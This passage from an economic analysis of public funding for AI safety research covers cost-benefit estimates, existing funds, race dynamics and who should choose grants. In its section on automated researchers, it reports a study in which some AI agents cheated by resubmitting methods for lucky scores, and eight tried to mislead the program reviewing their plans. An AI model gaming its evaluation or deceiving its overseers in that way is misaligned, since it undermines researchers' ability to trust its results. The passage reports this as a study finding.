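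These answers are probably too high. The March 2025 draft appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Jones estimates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP and eliminate only two thirds of that risk. If all ten years of spending were counted as a cost, the risk would have to be 10% instead of 1% to justify spending 15.8% a year, or 5% to justify 8.3%. The best amount would be zero if the risk were below about 2.4% and the other baseline inputs were unchanged. This correction is not in the paper. Even with it, anyone who accepts the median estimates of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers would have a case for very large spending.

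The assumption that removing half of the removable risk would take a year's GDP is also a guess, and the first few billion dollars might do far more good than it suggests. A simpler test is how much $7 billion would have to achieve to be worth spending. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The money would therefore be well spent if it lowered each American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by about one in 500,000. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, that means eliminating about one part in 5,000 of it.

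*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid an AI catastrophe, even if the risk is at the very low end of experts' estimates. But that is the most it should pay even if safety were guaranteed, and safety research might not work.

### Current spending

The Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute created in 2025, is one of the largest funds for independent alignment research. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the project's total funding at £27 million, or about $36 million, including OpenAI's contribution. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the Canadian and Australian governments are also partners. The project's website says it awarded more than £27 million in the first round alone,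 so it is unclear how much remains for future grants.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has much more money but broader aims. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", without saying when it would spend the money, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the resilience programme covers model safety, but also young users and preparation for natural and engineered diseases. In 2024 the foundation gave away only $7.6 million, including about $2 million in two grants for AI safety.

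| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | about $36 million | alignment research |
| OpenAI Foundation, from March 2026 | at least $1 billion in a year | health, jobs, communities and AI resilience |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | $1 billion | cyberdefence for essential services |
| A 1% levy on four companies' planned investment | about $7 billion a year | whatever the law specified |

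The third row comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Better cyberdefence could limit the damage from a dangerous AI system, but it would not make the system less dangerous. The table leaves out what firms spend on their own safety research. Gan's figure for this, 5% of their compute, is an assumption.

Each year, the levy would raise about 200 times the Alignment Project's whole fund. That is about 2% of the $350 billion a year that Bernie Sanders expects his proposed wealth fund to make available.

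### Could researchers use the money?

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost roughly £18 million, so a lack of money may have held back some good work. But at the same average, $7 billion a year would pay for almost 12,000 projects, about 15 times the number of applications. A government could spend the first tens of millions quickly, but it would need years to train enough people to use billions well.

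Money also can't get outside researchers access to an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. OpenAI said that frontier developers were uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large amounts of compute. A government could require firms to give approved researchers access, though this would pose some risk to the models' security. Compute is easier to buy. The Alignment Project offers up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to DIGIT, and a fund with billions could rent far more. If chips were scarce, the fund would have to outbid AI firms for some of them, which might slow the race slightly.

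AI systems could reduce the shortage of researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave research tasks to agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. They studied ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users even when they are wrong. For each fault, the experiment had four steps:

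1. Four agents reviewed earlier research.
2. Five other agents each proposed a way to correct the fault and spent about half an hour training a small model with it.
3. A separate program scored the trained model on several tests. It rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.
4. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

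For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers covered seven of the faults, and on each one the agents found a better method than the best human proposal, after about six hours on average. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while each researcher earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, excluding the chips used to train the small models, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

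The comparison favoured the agents. They could test and revise their ideas, which the people could not, and their result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. More seriously, the agents need a test that measures the fault. Customers already want many of the ten faults fixed, including invented facts and leaks of private information. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to research whose success is hard to judge, and an agent cannot work on a danger that nobody has discovered. Automation may therefore help least with the research that most needs public money.

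Even so, cheap agents would make a good new test more valuable, because thousands of them could start working on the problem as soon as someone could measure it. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. This is early evidence that AI could help align its successors, although the score covers only the same ten faults.

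Someone would also have to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from confirmed cheating, though a more capable agent might hide its cheating better.

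### Safer systems, faster race

In Gan's model, better safety research also gives firms more reason to hurry. It makes systems less dangerous, so waiting another month prevents less harm. The next table shows what happens when every firm has to use more of its compute for safety.

| Compute used for safety | Compute used for research by racing firms | Probability of catastrophe while racing | Probability under a common rule on research |
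|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points, even though firms race faster. If firms had kept their research at 50%, the probability would have fallen by about 29 points, according to a rough estimate from Gan's other results. The faster race cancels about a quarter of that gain.

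A public research fund might mainly make safety research more productive, rather than change how firms divide their compute. If researchers learned 25% more from each month of safety work, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63% at the original speed, but only to 66% once firms had sped up. If they learned twice as much, the figures would be 32% and 44%. In the cases Gan calculates, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

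So safety research still helps, most of all when there is no speed limit, but it is a poor substitute for one. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% cuts the risk by 21 percentage points in a race, but by less than 2 under a common speed limit. A government that could not pass a speed limit would therefore have a stronger reason to fund research. A tax on the prize could also reduce the offset. If the contest for the prize disappeared, racing firms would use less than 3% of their compute for research even with a 25% safety share, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 8%.

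The model probably exaggerates how much firms would speed up in the 25% case. They would use 75% of their compute for research and 25% for safety, leaving none to serve customers, whose revenue real firms need. The model also sets each firm's safety share in advance, so it cannot show whether firms would spend less on safety if the government spent more.

### When public money replaces private money

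In the example with three firms, one firm might pay for the first project by itself. If the government paid for it instead, no firm would fund the next project, which would cost 10 and be worth only 6 to each firm. The government would have spent 10 without adding any research. If it paid for all three worthwhile projects, the number funded would rise from one to three, but a third of the money would still replace private spending.

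A government could avoid much of this waste by funding work that firms have little reason to do. The Alignment Project supports some research of this kind, including work by economists at Yale and MIT on how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems. Public funds can also attract private money. The project began with just over £15 million and reached £27 million after OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. But these companies might otherwise have spent some of that money on their own alignment research.

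Some safety research could also speed up the race by making AI more useful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems to do what people preferred by having people compare examples of the systems' behaviour. OpenAI later used this approach to make ChatGPT follow instructions, which helped turn language models into a popular product. In Gan's baseline, arriving a month earlier adds about 6% to the total hazard, so a safety project that brought every firm's arrival forward by a month would have to remove roughly that much hazard to break even. A technique that speeds up the race might still be well worth funding if it could make future systems much safer.

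### Raising the money in time

The taxes that would do most to slow a race might pay for safety research too late. A tax on the prize brings in little until a firm has won, and firms owe nothing under the Windfall Clause until their profits are enormous. Researchers need the money before anyone builds the most dangerous systems. A government could borrow against the future revenue, but lenders would have to believe it would collect the tax. A small tax on chips or data centres would raise money sooner. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, and spend the revenue on safety research.

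Congress could earmark the revenue for safety research. Otherwise, researchers would compete with the direct payments, health care and other needs that Sanders wants his fund to support. But earmarked money could replace existing funding instead of adding to it. If a government already spent $1 billion a year on AI safety and earmarked $7 billion from a new tax, it could cut the original $1 billion, leaving researchers with $7 billion instead of $8 billion. The revenue would also fall if AI investment collapsed, although researchers might still need years to finish their work. A reserve fund could cover bad years.

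### Who would choose the research?

Who chooses the grants could matter as much as the amount of funding. The Alignment Project uses outside experts and a separate board to assess full proposals, and OpenAI said its contribution would not influence their choices. Independent selection is a useful safeguard because a company might prefer research that improves its products or makes its approach look safe.

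The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest, since much of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. It might hesitate to fund work that could lead to strict limits on the company. Christiano, who has spent years on alignment research, joined its board in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's website. His expertise could help the foundation choose better projects, but it would still own the shares. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that the foundation gave $50 million in October to 163 community groups for local services, arts and journalism. These grants exceeded the Alignment Project's whole fund.

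A government agency would not own shares in the firms unless the tax gave the government a stake. But officials might favour projects with quick, measurable results, which are also the easiest for firms and automated researchers to do. Several independent funders would be less likely to all overlook the same idea. They could also set aside some money for research that seems promising but has no standard test yet, and pay other researchers to check any results that firms wanted to rely on.
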